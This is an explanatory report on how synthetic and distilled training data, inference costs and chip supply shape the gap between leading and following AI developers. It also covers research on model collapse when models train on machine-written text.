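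Cheap expertise would not necessarily lead to many biological attacks. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, such attacks are rare partly because viruses make bad weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim them, and a bomb or a gun works better for almost any real goal. This argument applies less to people who want to kill indiscriminately, and it does not apply to cyberattacks, which the same article counts among the cheap and controllable alternatives.

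### Using, adapting and training a model

When people say a capability has spread, they may mean that more people can use a capable model, that more can adapt one, or that more can train one. Cheap data generation affects the three very differently.

Using a model requires either an API account or a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them. Cheap inference and open weights make this easier even if no one generates training data.

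The argument is strongest for adapting a model, which means fine-tuning it for a new purpose, perhaps one that its original developer tried to prevent. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so the cost of good examples matters more, and a developer can buy those from a teacher model and reuse them. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) listed synthetic data as one of the things that could make specialised fine-tuning cheaper, when researchers still disagreed about whether such data improved or damaged models. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples from R1 illustrate how little data fine-tuning can take.

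The argument only partly holds for training a capable model from scratch. Synthetic data makes post-training cheaper and can replace some of the natural text in pretraining, but the developer still has to pay for the pretraining run. Hoogland also conceded in the post on proliferation that, for the time being, training still needed industrial amounts of computing.

A shortage of chips limits how many developers can produce a capable model. Once such a model's weights are public, however, the shortage will not stop attackers from adapting it to do harm, because they don't need to train a model themselves.

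### What supporters hope to gain

Many people welcome the prospect of weaker developers catching up. Investors had expected huge profits at the leading AI companies, partly because few rivals could afford to follow them. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) describes how three Chinese models, nearly as powerful and far less expensive, put those profits in doubt within two months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They called it an exciting time to be a buyer of tokens. Followers may benefit less in the long run if thin profits leave the leaders with less money to train the next generation of teacher models.

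Researchers want models they can inspect. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert describes openness as a foundation of education and scientific progress, and says people support it partly because they fear leaving powerful AI in few hands. But nobody can repeat a model's training from its weights alone. A comparison in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full account of its data that the official definition of open-source AI requires.

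Developers who own a model also don't have to ask a company for permission. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Those models learn from recordings that Māori communities provided, so the example supports the value of ownership more than the value of cheap synthetic data.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, would like American developers to use distillation too. In Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), he suggests that there could be a case for "an American distillation regime". People who want a model to download and modify increasingly start with a Chinese one, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). They then depend less on American companies and more on Chinese ones, although a downloaded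 model keeps working even if its developer never releases another. Dependence is a more lasting problem for developers that learn from someone else's model. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

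## The case that the developers with the most computing power keep or widen their lead

Microsoft's Phi-4 had only 14 billion parameters, but on some difficult tests it matched GPT-4o, the model that generated its synthetic data. Hoogland thought this showed where training was heading, with each generation of models teaching the next. A developer can spend extra computation on inference to get better answers, then train the next model to give such answers directly. In Hoogland's account, GPT-4 had taught Phi-4, o1 was teaching GPT-5, and "GPT-6 will teach itself". Hoogland therefore expected developers without a leading model to fall further behind with each round.

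Hoogland later accepted that the teacher could be an open-weight model, though closed ones would probably stay better, and that running inference would become the bottleneck. That bottleneck still favours the leading companies because, even if everyone can download a good teacher, the developer with the most chips can ask it the most questions, discard the most bad answers and test the most versions of the resulting dataset.

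One person replied to Hoogland that if a rich developer finds a way to generate good training data for general reasoning, anyone who gets that data might be able to train on it cheaply, even if it was expensive to make. Another doubted that Phi-4 was evidence for either side, because a model can improve a lot on tasks that a computer can check without becoming more capable in general.

### Who gains from each way of saving computation

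In an essay, Anson Ho of Epoch AI proposes judging such disputes by who benefits more. The essay is about developers with roughly a tenth of a frontier company's computing power, but the gap between real companies can be wider. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Let *C* be a developer's computing power and *e* the progress it gets from each unit of it. The gap between a rich developer and a poor one is

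(*C*(rich) × *e*(rich)) / (*C*(poor) × *e*(poor))

Suppose the rich developer has ten times the computing power of the poor one. If *e* rises by the same factor for both, the gap stays at ten times. If a new technique multiplies *e* by 5 for the poor developer and by 1.25 for the rich one, the gap shrinks to 2.5 times. To close the gap, a technique would have to multiply the poor developer's *e* by ten times as much as the rich developer's. Ho applies this test to inventing new methods, copying other companies' methods and training on their models' outputs.

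AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, so the richest can test the most ideas. Some ideas also bring larger gains at larger scale, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Rich companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Poorer developers still invent things. DeepSeek, for example, introduced GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that saves computing power by scoring each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. A shortage of chips encourages such savings, and a small developer can take more risks because a failed training run costs it less.

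Ho concludes that rich developers probably have an advantage in invention, and points out that reasoning models came from OpenAI. That example is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Ho acknowledges, a rich company can have an idea that didn't require its wealth. Ho also doesn't rule out a breakthrough that lets a poorer developer compete at the frontier.

Copying can be fast. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came fairly close to matching it within seven months of its release, scoring 80% on one measure of accuracy to AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A follower also explores fewer dead ends, because a rival's success shows which direction is worth pursuing.

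Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them from having to find out what works. Rich companies copy too, most easily from developers that publish their models and methods. Ho cites an economic estimate that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value grows by 2% to 3%. The measure is not directly comparable, but an effect of that size is unlikely to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

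Training on a rival's outputs helps followers more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The leader can still benefit by distilling its own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Ho guesses, from patchy evidence, that training on a rival's outputs narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. One obstacle to closing it is that followers still have to do their own reinforcement learning.

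American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Ho thinks the gap in computing power between the two countries' developers is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. After that, much depends on China's own chip production and on how easily its companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

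### Turning search into a better model

A leading developer may not need a teacher at all. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a cycle for turning inference into a better model:

1. Amplify the model by giving it much more computation for each task, for instance to search through many possible answers.
2. Distil the results by training a new model to reach them without the search.
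3. Repeat the process with the new model.

Ord cites estimates that increasing inference on a task tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pretraining computation three- to tenfold. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. The second step builds part of the improvement into the model, so the next search starts from a higher level.

AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned entirely from data it generated itself. It began with a network with random parameters. For any position, the network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using the network thousands of times to explore how play might continue. This search found better moves than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves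 the search favoured and the winner of each game, and used the improved network to guide the search in the next round.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the earlier program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it won all 100 games of a match against that program. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games (about 1,160 rounds), when the network could no longer get much better at predicting the results of its own search.

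Its final strength depended heavily on whether it could search:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

On the Elo scale, a lead of *D* points means expected odds of 10^(*D*/400) to 1. Without search, the network played about as well as a human professional, but the odds against it beating AlphaGo Lee would have been roughly 50 to 1. Search added 2,130 points, giving odds of about 200,000 to 1 against the same network without search. Even after 1,160 rounds of distillation, the network had captured only part of what the search could do. Someone who copied it would still have needed computing power to run the search and get its best play.

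AlphaGo Zero did not learn from human games or from a stronger program. Once DeepMind had the method, it mainly needed computing power. A rival using the same method with a tenth of the computing power would have needed about 400 days to play as many games. But if DeepMind had shared the games from the final rounds of training, the rival could have trained on those and skipped most of the computation.

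### From Go to language

To apply the cycle to language models, Ord suggests having a model such as GPT-4o reason at length, then training the next model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning. This could fail if the gains run out early or if each new model needs many more parameters to absorb the results. Each round might also take too long, the process might need too many rounds, or engineers might need years to overcome the obstacles. And the method might work in mathematics and programming but not in areas such as essay writing, where no rules determine which of two answers is better in the way the rules of Go determine who has won.

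An earlier version of Ord's analysis, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), appeared that February. By October, Ord had added a caution that no leading company had yet been seen to make the cycle work for language models. Developers do use related methods. The Xiaomi researchers who trained specialists and combined them in one model improved it further by repeating the process, but they completed only two rounds, far fewer than 1,160.

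Ord's other conjectures from February 2025 have a mixed record. He thought pretraining might have stalled at about the level of GPT-4, but the October version moved the possible stall to GPT-5. He also suggested that if most of the growth in inference went into answering users' questions, developers would have less need for giant data centres. Open-weight models would also become much less important, because users would have to pay for all that inference themselves. Neither change is apparent in 2026, when companies are still building giant data centres and buyers treat the best open-weight models as serious alternatives to closed ones. The October version says only that open weights would become "somewhat" less important.

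Later evidence better supports the conjecture that developers would use more inference in training. xAI reportedly used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when developing Grok 4, although Ord saw little improvement in the resulting model.

Ord also thought that inference during training could speed up progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. But it began in April 2024, ten months before Ord's essay, so the essay can't be credited with predicting it. The acceleration also doesn't show that any company has made the full cycle work.

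### Keeping the best teachers inside the company

Ord expected outsiders to know less about the best models, because a company could improve a model through many rounds before releasing it, and this has largely happened. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could think the pace of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump.

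A company that keeps its best model to itself, or sells it only to selected customers, keeps followers from training on its outputs. If the company uses a new model internally for six months before selling access, and a follower then needs three months to collect answers and train on them, the follower will be nine months behind even if it matches the model perfectly. Meanwhile, the company can use the model to generate training data for its successor.

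A model kept secret earns nothing from customers, though, and frontier companies need that revenue to pay for chips. Secrecy also works poorly unless all the leading companies practise it, because a single rival that sells a comparable model, or publishes its weights, lets followers train on that model's outputs instead. The strongest model is not always the best one to learn from, so withholding the newest would mainly slow the spread of abilities that older models lack.

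### Using the best models for research

Frontier developers can also use more copies of their best models for their own research. In April 2026, Ho thought the benefits were perhaps noticeable but not decisive. Ho expected them to grow within a few years, and warned that these benefits could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

That September, Anthropic estimated that Claude, its family of models, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. A small developer can buy access to the same public models, but running agents on that scale takes a great deal of inference.

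Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude studied how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each kind of task was. "Led" means that the AI did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervised. The share had been below 1% in February, and Claude was not working fully autonomously on any of the tasks. Because Anthropic used its own model for the rating, the rapid rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

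The share also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would need 74% of the original time and would work about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps people with most of the remaining work. It could be smaller if the tasks Claude speeds up were never what held research up. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that research doesn't necessarily speed up as much as engineers' code output, because other work becomes the bottleneck.

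Researchers disagree widely about how much progress speeds up when people work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if people worked about five times as fast.

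METR then tried to measure the pace of progress more directly, using Anthropic's internal data (results summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

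If such gains build on one another, the leader could pull away quickly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI could eventually develop its own successor "given enough compute". This condition favours the companies with the most chips, since automated researchers need computing power for their experiments and their own inference.

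Anthropic's secrecy also suggests that followers could benefit from what it has learned. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Followers can also use AI in their own research, by paying for it or downloading open-weight models, so the leader's gap grows only if it benefits more than they do.

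Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader and both have been improving at the same pace. If only the leader doubles its pace, then after a year the follower will have reached the level that the leader reached seven and a half months earlier. If both double their pace, the delay will shrink to a month and a half.

Anthropic's faster pace began around October 2025, according to METR's comparison. More than a year later, Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was still only 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Unless the gap was much smaller to begin with, followers have probably sped up too, perhaps with help from the leaders' own models. But outsiders can compare only models they can test, so the estimate doesn't measure how far ahead the unreleased ones are.

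## What inference costs, and what a synthetic dataset costs

Whether cheap inference favours followers or leaders depends partly on which price has fallen. People who say that inference is getting cheaper may be referring to the price of a token, a fixed level of performance, or the best performance available. In 2024 and 2025, a fixed level of performance became several times cheaper each year, while the best performance became several times more expensive.

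Both can happen at once because the cost of a task depends on two things:

cost = tokens used × price per token

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the price of a token falls to a tenth, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens. Setting the new record therefore costs ten times as much as setting the old one did, even though reaching the old score now costs a tenth of what it used to.

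A fixed level of performance can also get cheaper while tokens get more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The total cost fell only threefold, which implies that each GPT-5.2 token cost almost three times as much as an o4-mini token.

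### The price of a token

Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* estimates the average price buyers pay per million tokens, weighted by each model's usage. At the end of August 2026 the index was 97 cents. That was its lowest since its launch in late 2025 and less than half its summer peak, according to 金融界's *Token支出指数创下历史新低 自峰值已腰斩* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. By 21 November it had fallen to 65 cents.

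The index falls when sellers cut prices or when buyers switch to cheaper models. Suppose half of all tokens come from a model that costs $2 per million tokens and half from one that costs 20 cents. The average is $1.10. If the cheaper model's share rises to 80%, the average drops to 56 cents, even though neither price has changed.

Switching to cheaper models seems to explain much of the fall in the average price paid per token in 2026. American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents in September, according to Ramp spending data reported by Fortune (2026). Between early August and September, frontier models' share of their usage dropped from about 53% to 45%. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) describes a larger shift on its own service, which gives developers access to models from many companies. The average price per token there fell 84% between early January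 and late November. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens at the start of December 2025 and 78% a year later.

The price of a token also depends on whether the model reads or writes it. An AI agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, and providers charge little for text they have already processed and stored (cached). On OpenRouter, a token the model writes costs 28 times as much as a cached token it reads. Agents' share of tokens rose from 19% to 79% during the year, which would have lowered the average price even if the price of written tokens had not fallen. A developer making a dataset pays mostly for written tokens, so an average price can understate its costs.

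The shortage of memory chips has not visibly slowed the fall in average prices. They fell 39% from October to November, even though renting AI chips became more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). In early November, 中财网's *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升* (2026) reported slightly higher rents for two of Nvidia's older chips, the H100 and H200, and a 2% fall for the newer B200. Prices might have fallen even faster with more memory available, but it is impossible to tell from the averages because buyers were switching models at the same time.

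### The price of a fixed level of performance

In March 2025, Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six tests and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each score. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell about 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi-4 beat its score for 12 cents per million tokens.

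These figures compare prices per token, so they leave out the extra tokens that reasoning models produce. Epoch AI has since acknowledged this, and added that developers' efforts to do well on particular tests may have exaggerated the fall in prices. Measuring the cost of whole tasks avoids the first problem. On a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, for example, GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task, while the cheapest mid-2025 model that matched its score cost about 0.14 cents.

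Gundlach and colleagues also measured whole tasks. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. They then fitted the equation

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

where β₂ gives the change in price over time for a given level of performance. Their main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. On the PhD-level science questions, the price fell about 5-fold a year, and on competition mathematics about 12-fold. On software tasks the estimate was also about 5-fold, but it came from only 13 data points and was too uncertain to rule out a rise.

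Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the fall in prices to better methods. They looked separately at open-weight models, because anyone can run these and competition should keep prices close to the cost of the chips. Prices for a fixed level of performance fell between 4- and 5-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of about 1.4, leaving a factor of roughly 3 for better methods. If methods are still improving at that rate, a shortage that stopped hardware from getting cheaper would slow the decline but not end it.

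The price fell fastest for the best performance. It fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on the science questions, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Rewriting web pages takes only a small model, so it is already cheap but may not get much cheaper.

### The price of the best performance

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test. Record-holding models were often larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

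In late 2026, some list prices fell while others stayed high or were set to rise. Park's *Three Labs Cut Frontier Prices in 72 Hours* reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta cut the prices of leading models within 72 hours of one another in early September, while restricted models with strong hacking skills stayed expensive. Google then launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, with both prices due to double on 1 December. Willison (2026) was puzzled that a sibling model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the same prices. Google said Argon uses fewer tokens per turn, a difference that a buyer comparing only list prices would miss.

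### Is inference a lasting burden?

Ord argues that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning will keep AI expensive to use. Reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which cost more to generate. A company can spread the cost of a training run over all its users, but inference costs grow with every use.

Ord also estimates, from a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1, that reinforcement learning gives a poor return on computation. Using 100 times as much inference raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning (two successive 100-fold increases) to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

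Jean-Stanislas Denain, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that each use can be expensive at first. But Denain doubts that the cost stays high, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. If the first AI able to build the web interface for a complex economic model charged $50,000 for the job, a tenfold yearly fall would cut the price to $500 in two years. Denain also distrusts the figure of 10,000, because it depends on a few points read off a chart whose axes lack numbers, and because newer reinforcement learning methods may get more from the same computation.

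Denain concedes that the price may not keep falling so fast. Models below a certain size may never make good general agents, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle and to do better on standard tests than in real use, so the measured fall in price may overstate the real one.

The two are mostly talking about different prices. Denain's reply applies to buyers who can wait a year or two, but a company that always wants the best performance faces the high initial price again with every new model. Similarly, a follower can buy training data as good as last year's best answers at a falling price, but a leader trying to push its own model further has to pay for inference at the limit of what that model can do.

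### A trillion tokens, three ways

A trillion tokens is about twice the size of FinePhrase and roughly a seventeenth of Trinity Large's training data. The table shows the estimated cost of generating that much text at the average market price, with a frontier model, and with a small open-weight model on rented chips.

| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average market price, end of August 2026 | 1 million × $0.97 | $970,000 |
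| Gemini 4 Carbon at its December price, reading a trillion tokens and writing a trillion | 1 million × ($4 + $20) | $24 million |
| Rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters on rented H100 chips | 30,200 chip-hours × $3.10 | $94,000 |

The last row uses a speed Niklaus and colleagues measured while making FinePhrase. Their rewriter produced about 33.1 million tokens per hour on each H100, and Silicon Data put the rent for that chip at $3.10 an hour in November 2026. A hundred H100s would finish the job in less than two weeks. FinePhrase itself would cost about $46,000 at the same rent.

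The $970,000 figure is uncertain. The index averages over both the tokens models read and the tokens they write, so a rewriter that reads as much as it writes would process two trillion tokens and cost $1.94 million, or $1.3 million at November's price of 65 cents. But a developer wouldn't choose an average model for this work, because a much smaller one does it about as well.

Larger rewriters make the text much more expensive. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion rewritten tokens, used a 70-billion-parameter model and took about 352,000 chip-hours. At that speed and today's chip rental prices, a trillion tokens would cost about $2.7 million, 29 times as much as with the small rewriter. When Niklaus and colleagues moved from rewriters with about a billion parameters to ones with 12 or 27 billion, generation took 5 to 10 times as long, and in most cases the models trained on the text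 did slightly worse.

A developer also has to pay for trial and error. Niklaus and colleagues generated more than a trillion tokens during their study, over twice as many as FinePhrase contains. They published their prompts, code and data, so other developers can skip that expense.

### Counting the computation

Even when the text is cheap, the developer still has to train on it. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, put both costs into one formula. Let *N* be the number of parameters in the model being trained, *D* the number of tokens it trains on, *N*ᵣ the number of parameters in the rewriter, and *R* the share of the training tokens that are rewrites. The total computation in FLOP is

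*C* = 6*ND* + 4*N*ᵣ*RD*

The first term is the usual six FLOP per parameter for each training token. The second covers the rewriter, which uses two FLOP per parameter to read each token of the original page and two more to write each token of the new one. Dividing the second term by the first gives the extra computation as a fraction of the training cost:

2*RN*ᵣ / 3*N*

For a training run of 10²² FLOP, Roberts and colleagues predicted that a mix of general web text and rewrites would work best with 32% rewrites. The table applies that share to models of several sizes.

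| Model being trained | Rewriter | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 5% |
| 22 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.6% |
| 70 billion | 1.7 billion | 0.5% |
| 70 billion | 70 billion | 21% |

A small rewriter adds proportionally less to the cost of training a larger model. This is one reason the best share of rewrites rose with the budget in the experiments, from under 10% in the smallest runs.

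The formula assumes that each rewrite is as long as the original and that the developer trains only one model on the rewrites, although reusing them would lower the computation per model. It also leaves out the computation used to train the rewriter, which was about ten times that of the 10²² FLOP run. Roberts and colleagues didn't have to do that training, because the rewriter is an open-weight model and its FinePhrase rewrites were already public.

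Generating text can take a larger share of the money than of the computation, because chips often do less work per second when they generate text than when they train a model. An H100 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second. By the formula, the FinePhrase rewriter performed about 63 trillion, whereas a well-run training job might manage 400 trillion. Each rewriting operation therefore took about six times as much chip time as a training operation, so the 0.5% in the table might be closer to 3% in money, which is still a small part of the total.

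Yu and Xiong measured the chip-hours used by their method, which repeatedly retrains a rewriter of about a billion parameters to suit the model that will be trained on its output. For a model with 400 million parameters, making the data took 59 of 221 chip-hours, or 26.7%. For one with 1.1 billion, it took 118 of 614, or 19.2%. The share fell as the model grew, as the formula predicts.

These shares are much larger than 0.5%, partly because the models were so small. The rewriter also needed its own reinforcement learning, which took nearly as much compute for the smaller model (26 chip-hours) as for the larger (29). But making the data would have taken an even larger share if the models hadn't trained on the same text many times. For the smaller model, generating a batch of rewrites took about four times as long as a single training pass over the natural text they came from.

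### Which data is cheap and which stays expensive

Rewrites are cheap because a small model can produce them, almost every attempt gives usable text, and the developer can keep the results. The task also doesn't get harder as the best models improve.

Correct answers to hard reasoning problems can be expensive because the model may need many attempts. At Gemini 4 Carbon's December price, a 10,000-token answer costs 20 cents. If the model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, a correct answer costs $2 on average. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a correct answer costs $200, and a set of 100,000 costs $20 million. A cheaper model may not help, because it may succeed even less often.

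Long agent tasks are expensive even when the agent succeeds. On OpenRouter in October, agents averaged 112 turns per conversation and 86,200 tokens per request, and about 99% of those tokens were input. If each turn is one request, a conversation involves about 9.7 million tokens, of which fewer than 100,000 are output. With Gemini 4 Carbon, the output would cost about $1.90 per conversation, and the input would cost another $1.90 if all of it were cached or about $38 if none were. Even with full caching, each million tokens of new text would cost about $40, more than 400 times as much as from the small rewriter. The developer also has to run the software that the agent works in.

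Reinforcement learning rollouts can combine all these costs, and a developer can't generate them with a smaller model or save them for later. Gundlach and colleagues expect the cost of reinforcement learning to rise with the cost of testing the best models, since both involve running those models on increasingly complex tasks.

If the cost of a given capability keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a correct answer to a difficult problem that costs $200 now will cost $20 to $40 in a year. That will help developers trying to match today's models, but by then the leading developers will need answers to harder problems.

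## Whether training on machine-written data works, and whether a model can exceed its source

Cheap training data is useful only if models learn from it. One reason to doubt that they will is model collapse, in which each model copies its predecessor's errors and adds its own. Another is that a model can only write what it has already learned, so its text should contain no new information. Collapse requires repeated rounds of training, but the second objection would apply even to a single round.

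Experiments so far suggest that collapse is mainly a danger when synthetic text replaces natural text. Models trained on a mixture of the two often do better than models trained on natural text alone, and on some tests they can beat the model that wrote the synthetic text.

### How models collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues asked in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024) what would happen if most of the text used to train new models came from older ones. They identified three sources of error. A finite sample of text misses rare things. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, as when fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also fail to find the best parameters.

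Sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose one document in 1,000 covers a rare topic, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them covers the topic is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If that happens, the successor never trains on the topic, and neither does any model after it. For a simple case like this one, Shumailov and colleagues proved that variety keeps shrinking until the models produce the same outcome every time. They call the loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the output hardly resembles the original data.

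They tested this on a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every 64-token passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real articles less well. These models produced more text that the original model rated as highly probable, but also some that it would almost never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round and trained for longer, performance fell only slightly.

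The experiment probably exaggerated the loss of variety. The models searched for the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random, which would make text less varied even if every model were perfect.

### Keeping the old data

In most early experiments on model collapse, researchers discarded the old data in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that this is unrealistic, because new text on the web is added to the old text instead of replacing it. They compared replacing the data with adding to it in linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly.

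The original data follow the rule *y* = *x*·*w* + noise, where *w* is a list of *d* true coefficients and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates *w* from *T* examples. It then produces new values of *y* for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. If each generation sees only its predecessor's output, the expected error of the *n*th model is

σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

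If each generation trains on the original data plus everything produced since, the expected error is

σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²)

The fraction at the front is the error of the first model, which was trained only on real data. When data accumulate, the *i*th batch makes up 1/*i* of the training set, so its noise moves the estimate only 1/*i* as far. Because the error is measured as a square, the batch adds 1/*i*² to the sum. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

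Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a developer who discards the old data but generates a larger batch each time. The error then grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which rises slowly but has no upper limit. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger batches | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
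| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the original data therefore matters more than generating a lot of new data. But even in the last column, every generation is worse than the one before. Synthetic data cannot help in this setting, because it consists of noisy copies that nobody has checked or improved. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly points out that a developer who keeps accumulating synthetic data can end up with a worse model than one trained only on real data.

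Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with model output in each round made later models worse, while adding the output to the existing stories kept the error steady or reduced it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a good first dataset, even if a model wrote it. With models that generate pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

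### Rare knowledge goes first

A model trained on machine-written data can deteriorate considerably before its average score shows it. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites evidence that vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning all become less varied over successive generations. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), performance on rare names and subjects declines early. If 1% of the questions in a test concern rare subjects, and a model's accuracy on those falls from 60% to 20%, its overall score drops by only 0.4 percentage points. Fluency is also a poor guide, since *SynthSentry* (2026) describes a divergence between such models' fluency and their factual accuracy.

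The usual remedy is to keep natural data in the mix. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* says that this works only while the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models become more fragile when their synthetic data comes from a few sources instead of many. If so, different developers' models may share the same gaps when they are trained on output from the same few open-weight teachers.

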